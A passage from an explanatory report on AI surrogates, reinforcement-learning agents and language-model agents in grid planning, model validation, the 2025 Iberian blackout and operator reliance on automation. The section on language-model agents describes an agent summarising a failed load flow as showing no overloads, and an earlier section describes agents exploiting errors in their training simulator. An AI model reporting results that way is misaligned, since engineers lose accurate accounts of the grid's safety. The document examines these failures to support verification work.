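Researchers are working on these weaknesses. The benchmark *PFΔ* (2025) includes cases close to the point where no solution exists. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) tests whether more varied training data and random changes to the network's structure help surrogates generalize to new grids.

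### Checking a surrogate

Engineers can partly check a surrogate's load flow without knowing the correct answer. The voltages determine the flow on every line, so evaluating the equations once shows whether power balances at each bus. This takes much less computation than solving the equations from scratch.

The test is least informative near the limit. In the town example, a power imbalance equal to 1% of the maximum corresponds to a voltage error of about 0.15 percentage points at half load, but nearly 5 points just below the maximum. The imbalance also does not always grow with the error. In the test with longer lines, LUMINA's imbalance stayed at 136 megawatts while its generator outputs became less and less accurate.

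A safer method is to use the surrogate's answer as the starting point for a conventional solver, one of the uses that *GridSFM* (2026) describes. The solver then either finds a valid solution or reports failure, so a bad starting point wastes time but doesn't produce a false result. Jolotia and Pareek cite a test on a 10,000-bus grid in which the solver never succeeded from GridSFM's starting point. Running the solver also gives up some of the surrogate's speed advantage.

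A solver cannot recover cases that an earlier step has screened out, a limit that also applies to the final AC check in GridOptions. If planners use a surrogate to search a million scenarios for overloads and run a solver only on those the surrogate flags, they can estimate how many overloads it missed by solving a random sample of the rejected scenarios. If they check 3,000 and find no overloads, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the rejected scenarios contain one, which still allows for up to about 1,000 missed overloads in the million.

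### Choosing the action

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns which actions to take by trying them in a simulator. RTE made this approach popular for power grids through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. In the 2022 competition, agents had to operate a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, and could act every five minutes.

The state is what the agent knows at each step, such as the load on each line, the output of each generator and the current connections. An action can change the connections at a substation, redirect generation or charge a battery. After each action, the simulator calculates the new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when the lines are less overloaded. The agent learns to maximise the total of present and future rewards:

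$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overload 100 steps from now (a little over eight hours) counts 37% as much as one now.

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning agent, which adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising switching actions, and the software simulates different sequences of actions that could follow each one, several steps ahead. It then chooses the action after which the grid keeps running longest. During training, the network learns from the choices this search makes, so its suggestions improve and later searches finish sooner.

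The agent also followed rules its developers wrote by hand. It looked for remedies only when the most heavily loaded line was close to its limit, and returned the grid to its normal connections when conditions were safe. A separate program calculated the redispatch. Compared with redispatch alone, using the agent with redispatch reduced the average amount of redispatch by 60% and raised the survival rate, a measure of how well the agent keeps the grid in operation, from 75% to 82%. These figures come from a deliberately difficult competition that included simulated attacks on the grid, so they don't show how often an agent would fail in ordinary operation.

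In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) applied the agent to day-ahead planning. They added a setting that lets an operator favour switching or redispatch, and tested the agent on 246 simulated days with congestion but without attacks. Redispatch alone left 0.68% of the original overload, and switching alone left 5.2%. An even balance of the two left 0.39% and needed about a fifth as much redispatch as the redispatch-only case.

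In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, researchers at TenneT and Radboud University trained neural networks to imitate a program that finds good switching actions through many load-flow calculations. They chose this over reinforcement learning, which often produces agents that do nothing because the grid's normal connections are usually satisfactory and better ones are rare. On a 14-substation test grid, graph-based networks handled line outages that were absent from the training data better than plain networks did. On familiar outages, however, a plain network did better than the simpler of two graph designs, which represented only the current connections and not those that a switching action could create.

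### From the training simulator to a real grid

An agent that does well in a simulator has learned to control the simulator, which is simpler than a real grid. In the competition software, each substation has two busbars, while a real one may have more. The agent sees the complete state of the grid, and its switching actions carry no penalty. A real operator has to work with missing and faulty measurements, and to consider equipment wear, crew availability and neighbouring grid companies.

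Training can also amplify the simulator's errors, much as a wide search does in the optimizer's curse. The agent tries very many actions and repeats those that earn high rewards, including any whose benefits the simulator overstates. If the simulator sets a power line's limit too high, the agent will learn to send power over it, and this will appear to work in every further test in the same simulator.

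Fuxjäger and colleagues tested part of this problem by changing the wind power after the agent had planned its actions. In two tests, they raised or lowered all wind power by 10%. In two others, they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made congestion much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. The researchers expect lower savings on a real grid than in the simulator, partly because operators would reject switching actions that bring little benefit.

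A solver can use the AC load flow to check, with little computation, whether a single proposed action or a recommendation to do nothing satisfies the N-1 rule. This does not establish whether the agent overlooked a better action, because finding out would require the search that the agent was meant to replace. Engineers also cannot check the agent's behaviour in every possible state. They can test it on many simulated days, but those days may not include a rare combination of weather and outages.

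### Operating the simulation tools

A grid study involves a lot of routine work. An engineer loads a model of the network, changes it, runs several programs, reads long tables of results and starts again with new assumptions. Developers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do some of this work. The language model turns a request in ordinary language into commands for the existing programs, which still calculate the load flow, and then summarises their results.

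In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) of RTE describe a prototype that connects language models to pypowsybl, an open-source simulation library that RTE uses internally. The prototype uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI systems access to other software. It offers 34 tools, including ones for loading a network, disconnecting a line, running AC and DC load flows and checking the N-1 rule.

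RTE envisages a workflow in which a planning agent breaks the request into steps and shows the plan to the engineer. After the engineer approves it, other agents run the programs and report back. The server keeps the network in memory between steps so that each step can build on the last. It also filters the results, because a full N-1 analysis can produce more data than a language model can process at once. The agent can retrieve the details on request. Another tool exports the study as a Python script that an engineer can inspect.

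In preliminary tests, the agent completed N-1 studies on standard test systems and on RTE grids of realistic size. It loaded the network, created the list of outages and retrieved the filtered results. Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates. They plan to first test the tools in isolation, then the agents, and finally how useful the system is to RTE staff.

The tests show that such a connection works, but they don't show how often the agent makes mistakes. Even a small error rate adds up over a long study. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-step studies will contain at least one error.

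Some of these errors would be unusual in a conventional program. An agent may study the wrong case, for example by disconnecting a line for one test and not reconnecting it, so that every later result describes a grid without that line. It may also confuse two numbering systems and use a different "line 171" from the one the engineer meant.

The agent can also confuse units. Grid programs often express power as a fraction of 100 megawatts, so a new factory that needs 50 megawatts appears as 0.5. If the agent enters 0.5 in a field that expects megawatts, it simulates a factory with one hundredth of the real demand. The load flow runs normally but overstates the grid's spare capacity.

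A failed calculation can lead to a reassuring summary. If a load flow finds no solution, the table of overloads may be empty because the program never calculated any. A language model given only the empty table may report that there are no overloads, even though the failure may be a sign of voltage collapse.

Ordinary software can catch some of these mistakes with little effort. It can confirm that each calculation reached a solution, compare the numbers in the summary with the stored results and rerun the exported script. But if the script contains a wrong line number or unit, rerunning it will repeat the error. To find that kind of error, someone who knows what the study was meant to examine has to compare the request with the case the agent ran.

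Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a similar American system, in which every numerical result comes from established tools. The developers tested it on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5, and report that it consistently produced correct results. Taking the numbers from a solver prevents the language model from inventing them, but the agent can still give the solver the wrong problem.

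### Grid tools in the Genesis Mission

GridMind is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. By October 2026, the Department of Energy had selected 297 projects across all fields of science. Its largest published plans for the grid concern surrogate models.

In September 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory announced a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop GridFM, a foundation model for the electric grid. It is meant to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan connections for large new customers such as data centres. Several utilities are taking part, including Con Edison and the New York Power Authority. GENCO, which shares a lead researcher with the project, is an early step in the same effort.

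In POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, programme director Darío Gil gives the example of a Texas grid study with 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 outages and ten daily demand patterns in five-minute steps. It would require more than 10 billion load flows. Gil says this would take 20 years with conventional methods and expects GridFM to do it in two months. That is about a billion load flows every six days, well short of the project's goal of a billion a day.

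Hendrik Hamann, who leads the GridFM project, says in Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* that simulation studies for connecting data centres now take minutes instead of months or years. This is what the technology can do in a demonstration, and the three-year project is meant to turn it into a tool for utilities. Faster load flows also do not shorten the other parts of a connection study, such as collecting correct data from the applicant.

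Another Genesis project addresses that problem. According to Gil, 80 to 90% of applications to connect to the grid contain deficiencies, and the Department of Energy is developing AI agents to help applicants correct them before applying. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) announced a further project, led by Arizona State University, to develop a scenario-planning tool. All of these projects are in research or development, and their published descriptions do not report routine use by grid operators.

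The results from Jolotia and Pareek are relevant to GridFM because planners study grids with new lines and higher demand, and the tested surrogates had the most trouble with those changes. The project may train its next model on such cases. Missed overloads are a bigger problem when the search is large. If a random check of 3,000 rejected scenarios found no overloads, a search of a billion scenarios could still have missed up to a million.

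### What a check by simulation misses

If a trusted solver checks every recommendation before anyone acts on it, calculation errors by a learned surrogate or agent can waste time but cannot cause a dangerous action. For example, if a surrogate estimates a line's loading at 94% and the solver calculates 104%, the operator sees the overload and rejects the plan.

As with a wrong forecast in GridOptions, the check cannot reveal an error in inputs that both calculations share. Suppose a line can normally carry 100 megawatts but only 90 on a hot, windless day, and nobody has updated the limit. A plan that sends 95 megawatts over the line appears to load it to 95% in both the surrogate and the solver, when the true figure is 106%.

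The solver also calculates only the scenarios it receives. An agent may test the loss of each line separately but not the loss of two lines on the same towers at once, which a storm could cause. The summary would then give a false impression of safety even though every calculation was correct.

Errors in the simulator are harder to find because the learned part inherits them. A surrogate trained on a solver's results can't correct the equations or the grid model behind them. Even real data may not be fully independent. Puech and colleagues validated GENCO with a year of data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. These data record real operating conditions, but they are the output of the utility's state estimator, so they may contain errors from its network model.

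Conventional tools have these weaknesses too, but machine learning can make them harder to notice. A conventional solver often fails when its inputs contradict each other, while a neural network normally still returns an answer. Puech and colleagues present this as an advantage for state estimation, because GENCO returns a good estimate even when the standard method finds no solution.

In the 2003 blackout, however, the failure of MISO's state estimator was the sign that its model showed a line in service when it was out. A learned estimator might have given staff a usable picture of the grid during that hour, but they would still have needed to see where the estimate disagreed with the measurements to find the wrong line status.

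## When a model is valid enough to act on

Checking a surrogate against a conventional solver can reveal the surrogate's mistakes, but not whether the grid model behind both resembles the real grid. Engineers test that by comparing the model with measurements, and how close a match they need depends on what the model is for. A water model may be accurate enough for teaching new operators how a pump failure unfolds but too inaccurate for deciding which pump to switch off tonight.

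### Testing a model of one pipe

Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use, and a model can fail it even after passing verification. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong by a given amount. Credibility is the degree of trust that this evidence justifies for a particular use.

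The water pipe in the earlier example is 1 km long and 30 cm wide. The utility wants to know whether a hydrant at the far end would have enough pressure during a fire, when the pipe has to carry 150 litres per second. Its engineers first verify the program by calculating the head loss by hand for a flow of 100 litres per second and a smoothness coefficient $C$ of 130. They get 6.4 m, which matches the program's output.

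A crew then measures the real loss at that flow and finds 10.4 m. The program solved its equation correctly, but for a smoother pipe than the one in the ground, so the model passes verification but fails validation. The engineers lower $C$ to 100, and the corrected model matches new measurements at flows between 20 and 100 litres per second.

The measurements fit any $C$ between 95 and 105, so the predicted loss at the fire flow ranges from 20.2 to 24.3 m, with a best estimate of 22.1 m. Suppose that 40 m of head is available and the hydrant needs 17 m. The best estimate leaves enough, at 17.9 m, but the highest predicted loss leaves only 15.7 m. Although the model has passed validation for ordinary flows, it therefore cannot establish whether the hydrant will have enough head. The fire flow is also higher than any the crew tested, which makes the model less credible for this use. The simplest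 remedy is to open the hydrant and measure.

Comparing two programs is a form of verification. ENTSO-E's *Public report SPD dynamic model v2* (2024) describes a model of the Continental European grid built for two simulation packages and compares its behaviour across packages. Agreement between them is good evidence that both solve the equations properly, but it would not reveal that both versions represent a power station wrongly.

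### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance variation and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. Nobody can know how much water households will be using when a fire breaks out. The pipe's smoothness has a definite value, but the utility has not measured it precisely. A better test would narrow the range for $C$ but would not make household water use more predictable.

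A calculation that treats a lack of knowledge as random variation can badly understate risk. Suppose a utility has 100 identical pumps and doesn't know whether their annual failure rate is 2% or 6%, but considers both equally likely. If it treats the average, 4%, as the known rate, it calculates a 2% chance of nine or more failures in a year. But the chance is almost zero at the lower rate and about 15% at the higher one, so the correct figure is their average, about 7%. Random variation partly evens out across 100 pumps, but an error in the rate affects all of them.

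The distinction also helps planners decide what to do next. They can pay for inspections if most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but if most of it comes from chance, inspections won't help much and planners need spare pumps.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 (2018), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, gives a method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. It was written for medical devices, but the reasoning applies equally well to a digital twin.

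Users of the method first state the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. They then rate how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. These ratings together make up the model risk. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests the model has to pass. Users set the required accuracy before they see the results.

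Suppose a water utility builds a twin to train operators, and a year later someone proposes using it for live advice. The software is the same, but the assessment is not:

| | Training | Live advice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the trainee respond correctly when a pump stops? | Which pumps can stop tonight while every customer keeps at least 15 m of head? |
| Weight of the model | Moderate, because an instructor can correct it | High, because gauges cover only a few points |
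| Harm from an error | The trainee learns a wrong detail | Customers lose pressure, and dirty groundwater may enter through leaks |
| Evidence needed | Pressures move the right way at a realistic speed | Errors of known size at places without gauges, on hot days as well as ordinary ones, with current valve positions |

A year of successful use in training provides almost none of the evidence needed to trust a twin for live advice. The utility could run new tests or rely less on the model. For example, it could install a gauge at the point with the lowest pressure and have operators restart a pump when the reading falls below 18 m. An error in the twin would then do less harm, so the utility would need less evidence before acting on its advice.

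Training operators on a digital twin can be risky when it covers an emergency that none of them has experienced, because a flaw in the model could lead all of them to learn the same mistake.

V&V 40 has no formula for turning the two ratings into a number of tests, so two teams could reach different answers for the same twin. However, both teams have to write down their reasons, which lets others dispute them. The National Academies found a lack of standards for reporting such assessments as engineers make more use of machine learning and other empirical models. They also found that too little attention is paid to how confident users can be in the outputs.

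### The case against validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By verification they meant proof of truth, which is a much stronger standard than an engineer's check on a program. One of their concerns was the use of models to judge whether a site could safely hold radioactive waste. Officials called such models validated, which the public could easily take to mean true.

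They argue that people can prove a statement in arithmetic or logic because the system is closed, with all its terms and rules set in advance, but that natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for rock that nobody has drilled, uses a single average for a block of ground that varies inside, and relies on measurements that themselves involve assumptions.

A comparison with data therefore tests the model together with all of these inputs and assumptions. If the prediction fails, the modeller cannot be sure which part is wrong, and if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled each other out. Different models can also give the same output, like the two painting models that both matched every year on record.

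Agreement with observations can confirm a model to some degree, and more strongly if the observations are many and varied, but it cannot prove the model true. If a model predicts a head of 46 m and the gauge shows 46 m, the model may still be wrong, because an incorrect model can produce the correct number. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are mainly useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

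Engineers reply that a model needs to be adequate for a purpose, not true. The philosopher Wendy Parker worked out this position in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). The DC load flow assumes that every voltage is normal, which is false of any real grid, yet grid companies can use it to sort thousands of switching plans. A water utility only has to claim that its model's errors stay below, say, 3 m under listed conditions, and it can test that claim.

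This answers the demand for truth, but the rest of the argument still applies. A claim that errors will stay below 3 m also covers future evenings, and a closed valve or two errors that stop cancelling each other out can make it false. Power grids and waterworks are open in the same sense as natural systems, even though they are built, because they depend on weather, customers and other companies' equipment.

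The argument is therefore strongest where forecasts take a long time to check. A utility can compare a forecast of tomorrow's pressures with measurements within a day, so it gets hundreds of tests a year. RTE will have spent much of its painting budget before it can check a forecast for 2050. Validation can be a routine with a known error rate for models that are tested as often as the utility's, but a model like RTE's is more accurately described as "confirmed so far".

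### Conditions outside the tested range

A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to be accurate enough. Operators often need advice most when conditions leave that range, such as during a heatwave or after several failures. The National Academies list validation under such conditions as an area that needs research.

Willcox and Segundo suggest that developers can rely mainly on data where data are plentiful and cover the conditions of the decision. Where a twin has to predict far beyond its data, they suggest building it around a mathematical model of the system and using the data to adjust that model. If a crew has tested a pipe only up to 100 litres per second, for example, engineers have some reason to trust the friction formula at 150, but much less reason to trust a curve fitted to the measurements.

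Physical equations can still fail outside the tested range if new effects appear there. For example, protection equipment at a solar park has no effect on the grid at normal voltage, but disconnects the park above a certain voltage. A model that omits this equipment would match every measurement taken at normal voltage but fail when the voltage exceeded that limit.

A warning that appears whenever an input leaves its tested range will appear too often to be useful if a twin has many inputs. If a twin has ten independent inputs and the tests covered the middle 90% of each, at least one will be outside its range on about 65% of ordinary days. The warning can also miss an untested combination, such as a hot day with a low tank, if each input is within its own range. Engineers therefore have to work out which inputs and combinations change the answer.

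### Actions that nobody has taken

Historical records show what happened after the actions operators chose, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Operators also choose their actions for reasons that affect the outcome.

Suppose a grid company has records for 100 windy and 100 calm days. Splitting one substation lowers the heaviest line loading from 105% to 95% on a windy day and from 80% to 72% on a calm one. Operators split it on 90 of the windy days and 10 of the calm ones. The average loading is 92.7% on days with the split and 82.5% on days without it. A program that learned from these averages would predict that splitting the substation raises the loading by about ten percentage points, although the split lowers the loading on both windy and calm days.

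Analysts can correct this by comparing windy days only with other windy days. But if operators had split the substation on every windy day, there would be no windy days without the split to compare with. Neither more records of the same kind nor a more powerful learning method would help. A physical simulation can still calculate the missing case, but the evidence for its result comes from the equations and from tests of other actions.

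Direct evidence comes only from taking the action. A grid company can start when a mistake would do little harm, such as on a mild night with plenty of spare capacity. When operators consider two plans equally good, they can also choose between them at random. Over time, these random choices produce records in which the plan used does not depend on the weather. This approach does not work for emergency measures, because nobody wants to test them on a healthy grid.

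### Failures too rare to count

Suppose that a tool has given good advice in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$, the result is about 1%, so the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the tool fails less than once in 100 times. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 82 years at one recommendation a day. If one failure occurs, the required number rises to about 47,000.

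Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If the 300 evenings cover only 30 weather patterns, each lasting ten days, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials, which would raise the bound to about 10%. Updating the software also weakens the older evidence, because the trials tested a different version.

A simulator can run 30,000 trials in a short time, but these trials only put an upper limit on a tool's failure rate inside the simulator. A tool developed on that simulator shares its errors, so the trials may not reveal them.

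Testing the dangerous conditions separately takes fewer trials. Suppose a certain kind of storm occurs on 1% of days, and the tool gives good advice in each of 300 independent storm cases. Its failure rate in such storms is then below about 1%, so they lead to a failure on fewer than one day in 10,000. The engineers needed 300 trials to show this instead of 30,000. They still need a separate argument for the other 99% of days, and they have to know in advance which conditions are dangerous and how common they are.

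Data cleaning can make rare cases even harder to study. A program that removes odd readings as sensor faults may also remove the few genuine records of an emergency, so developers need methods to tell the two apart, as Willcox and Segundo point out.

### Validating a twin that keeps changing

Unlike a conventional model, which can stay the same after it passes its tests, a digital twin takes in new data and its developers replace parts of it, so old test results may no longer apply. The continual validation that the National Academies call for therefore has to account for changes in the physical system, the models, the data and the decision. If a utility validates a twin for energy costs and then begins to use it for pressure advice, the utility has to run different tests, even if the software is the same.

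After each model update, engineers can rerun a fixed set of past cases that includes rare and difficult ones. They can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without using its recommendations. If the two versions' recommendations differ, the engineers investigate why before switching.

They also need to check the twin's uncertainty estimates. If it gives 90% prediction intervals for 100 independent forecasts, about 90 of the intervals should contain the measured value. Chance could easily make the count anything from 84 to 96, but 80 would suggest that the intervals are too narrow.

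A good average can hide a failure under particular conditions. If a twin's prediction intervals contain 95% of outcomes on ordinary days but only 45% on hot days, and one day in ten is hot, the overall figure is 90%. Engineers therefore have to track hot days separately. They should also track the width of the intervals, because a twin can reach 90% with intervals too wide to be useful to an operator.

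Tracking makes little difference unless someone acts on it, so the company needs a rule for taking the twin out of use. It could withdraw the twin when 82 or fewer of the last 100 outcomes fall inside their intervals. In any one check, the company would have about a 1% chance of withdrawing a sound twin and about a 96% chance of withdrawing one whose true coverage had fallen to 75%. But with one forecast a day, 100 outcomes take more than three months to collect, so the company should withdraw the twin immediately after a sudden change, such as a new pipe or a failed sensor. The rule should also state what operators use in the meantime and who may put the twin back into service.

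Research reviews from 2026 treat much of this as work still to be done. Chen and colleagues describe methods for continual validation and for detecting when a twin has drifted from its system. But their topics for future research include how to validate a twin with limited live data, monitor whether it is still within its operating range, and certify it over its lifetime. The earlier review they consider closest to their own did not cover whether decisions stay reliable as the physical system changes. Lam and colleagues warn that unexpected changes may go unnoticed in models that keep learning. Willcox and Segundo wrote in 2024 that continual validation of twins with real-time updates was not yet computationally feasible. Companies may do more than they publish, but an outsider has little basis for assuming that a twin in service gets such tests.

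### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report. The panel found that several weaknesses, rather than a single cause, combined to raise the voltage quickly, and power stations disconnected one after another. It was Europe's first blackout of this kind.

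Operators control voltage with equipment that supplies reactive power to raise the voltage nearby or absorbs it to lower the voltage. A high-voltage line also supplies reactive power when it carries little load, so the voltage tends to rise when flows across the grid are low.

Red Eléctrica (2026), which runs the Spanish grid, points out that according to the final report, all the analyses showed the grid meeting every required security criterion, including the N-1 rule, on the day of the blackout. The company has an interest in this reading, since others blame it for the blackout.

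In its account of the incident, Red Eléctrica (2025) considered the power stations it had scheduled sufficient for dynamic voltage control, in which stations automatically adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. That conclusion is correct only if the stations respond as expected.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing on the findings, explains that some conventional power stations did not keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time, as the rules required. The rules did not specify how stations should respond when the voltage changed quickly, and stations that missed the target faced no economic consequence.

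Wind and solar parks did not respond to voltage at all. They operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power $Q$ stayed in a constant ratio to their output $P$:

$$Q = P\,\tan(\arccos f)$$

Here $f$ is the power factor. At a typical value of 0.98, a park absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt it produces. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use this formula to estimate what happened when large parks cut their production by about 500 megawatts between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48. The cut removed about 100 megavars of absorption while the voltage was already rising.

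Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when oscillations in the grid temporarily lowered the voltage. They had also cut exports and reconnected lines to stop the oscillations, which worked but raised the grid's voltage.

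### From one disconnection to a collapse

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 megavars, so the voltage rose further. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, 928 megawatts disconnected in several regions within the next two seconds, and the AC lines to France had disconnected by 12:33:21.

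When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe and well below the 435 kilovolts that Spanish rules allowed at times. An operator comparing the grid voltage with its limit would have found nothing wrong. But the panel documented cases in which protection equipment reacted to the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which that comparison leaves out. It also found protection thresholds set below the required values, and plants that disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass.

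Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, whereas the N-1 rule covers only one failure. The disconnections were not independent, because each one raised the voltage at the plants still connected. The usual argument for planning around one failure, that several at once are very unlikely, therefore did not apply.

These facts do not show that a faulty simulation caused the blackout. The simplified cause tree in ENTSO-E's briefing covers narrow voltage margins, generators, reactors and line loading, but not model or forecast errors. It is reasonable to infer only that a study that assumed every station behaved as the rules required would have overestimated the grid's voltage control, however accurately the software solved the equations.

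The parties still disagree about the planning. Marina Serrano, president of the association of large Spanish electricity companies, blames Red Eléctrica for operating with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional machines that can control voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). Red Eléctrica replies that the panel did not list its scheduling among the causes. The panel's report does not assign liability.

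*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI and sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, notes that day-ahead and real-time voltage studies depend on accurate models and timely reassessment. One generator became unavailable the night before the incident, and nobody had replaced it by the next day. Operators then carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning. Control-room tools typically recalculate every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can leave their results out of date. EPRI did not review the final investigation report, and the reports it did review did not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

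The panel also used simulation to study what would have prevented the collapse. According to Red Eléctrica, panel members from outside the company found that the blackout would not have happened if the conventional stations had absorbed more reactive power. Power Magazine reports another result, that more inertia (the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Investigators can check such a simulation against recordings of the real collapse, but they have no recordings of these hypothetical cases.

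### What the panel recommended on models and data

Several of the panel's recommendations would give engineers better information about how equipment actually behaves. Grid companies should verify generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. They and manufacturers should study small generators such as rooftop solar, which were largely unmonitored and which disconnected as the voltage rose. Operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive power is still available.

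The panel asked grid companies to share dynamic models, which represent changes from second to second, as part of a joint effort to counter oscillations. It also wanted a standard procedure for saving a common model of the European grid immediately after a major event, so that investigators in different countries can simulate the same situation.

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel investigating the blackout had significant difficulty obtaining high-quality data from several distribution and generating companies, and that some information was still missing when it wrote its first report. The panel therefore recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that the next investigation does not have to wait for legal negotiations, but all of its recommendations are voluntary.

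Albustami and Taha propose a tool that would look for this kind of cascade in advance. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage at every protection device and predicts which plants would disconnect next. On a simulated 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, and on four smaller test grids, it identified every event that led to a further disconnection within the time the devices take to react. These results agreed with a more detailed simulation, but a grid company would still have to check whether its records of protection settings match the equipment in the field.

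By the end of October 2026, Spain had 15 gigawatts of renewable plants with approval to help control voltage, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could do so (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). Planners can now include voltage control from these plants in their studies, but they need measurements to confirm that the plants deliver it.

The plans for restarting the grid have had even less testing. On the day of the blackout, operators tried and failed to restart several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, from their own power stations, and had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. In *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, González (2026) reports the regulator's warning that the restoration process has never been fully tested. The panel recommended realistic restart tests of the power stations at least every three years.

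## How operators rely on recommendations

Even a well-validated tool can lead to a bad decision, because the operator may reject a good plan or accept a bad one. In 1997, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described four ways people relate to automation, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises as use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is imposing it without regard for the people it affects.

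All of these could happen with a planning tool like TenneT's. An operator misuses the tool by approving the top plan without noticing that the solar forecast is out of date, and disuses it by ignoring a plan that would clear the overload and paying for redispatch instead. Managers abuse it if they cut the evening shift because the software now does the searching, leaving nobody with time to check its plans.

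Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, without looking for contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. FirstEnergy's operators overlooked problems this way in 2003, when they took the lack of new alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

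Disuse attracts less attention, but it may be more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found too little reliance on AI more often than too much, although the results depended heavily on context. Disuse is also harder to notice, because a company that pays for unnecessary redispatch sees an ordinary bill rather than an accident.

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator with good awareness of a chemical tank knows, for example, that the pressure is falling because of a faulty controller and that the tank will reach its limit in about four minutes. An operator can take the right action without knowing any of this by following instructions, but would be in trouble if the instructions stopped or were wrong.

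### Trust, reliance and agreement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sorts the research on AI advice using the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Operators may follow a tool they distrust because they have no time to do anything else, or never open a tool they trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did.

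Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this, a person has to tell good advice from bad in each case. The rate at which people agree with a machine does not show whether they can. Suppose that three operators each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right:

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Agreement with the tool | Correct decisions |
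|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| B | 83 | 7 | 86% | 90 |
| C | 78 | 2 | 86% | 80 |

Operators B and C agree with the tool equally often, but C makes twice as many mistakes. Operators A and B make equally many correct decisions, but A never catches an error. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice the operator accepts and $c$ the share of wrong advice the operator rejects, then:

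$$\text{share of correct decisions} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c$$

When the tool's advice is right 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), the overall score depends nine times as much on accepting right advice as on catching errors. The better the tool, the less this score reflects the operator's ability to notice when it fails. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends measuring the ability to catch errors together with the ability to leave correct output alone.

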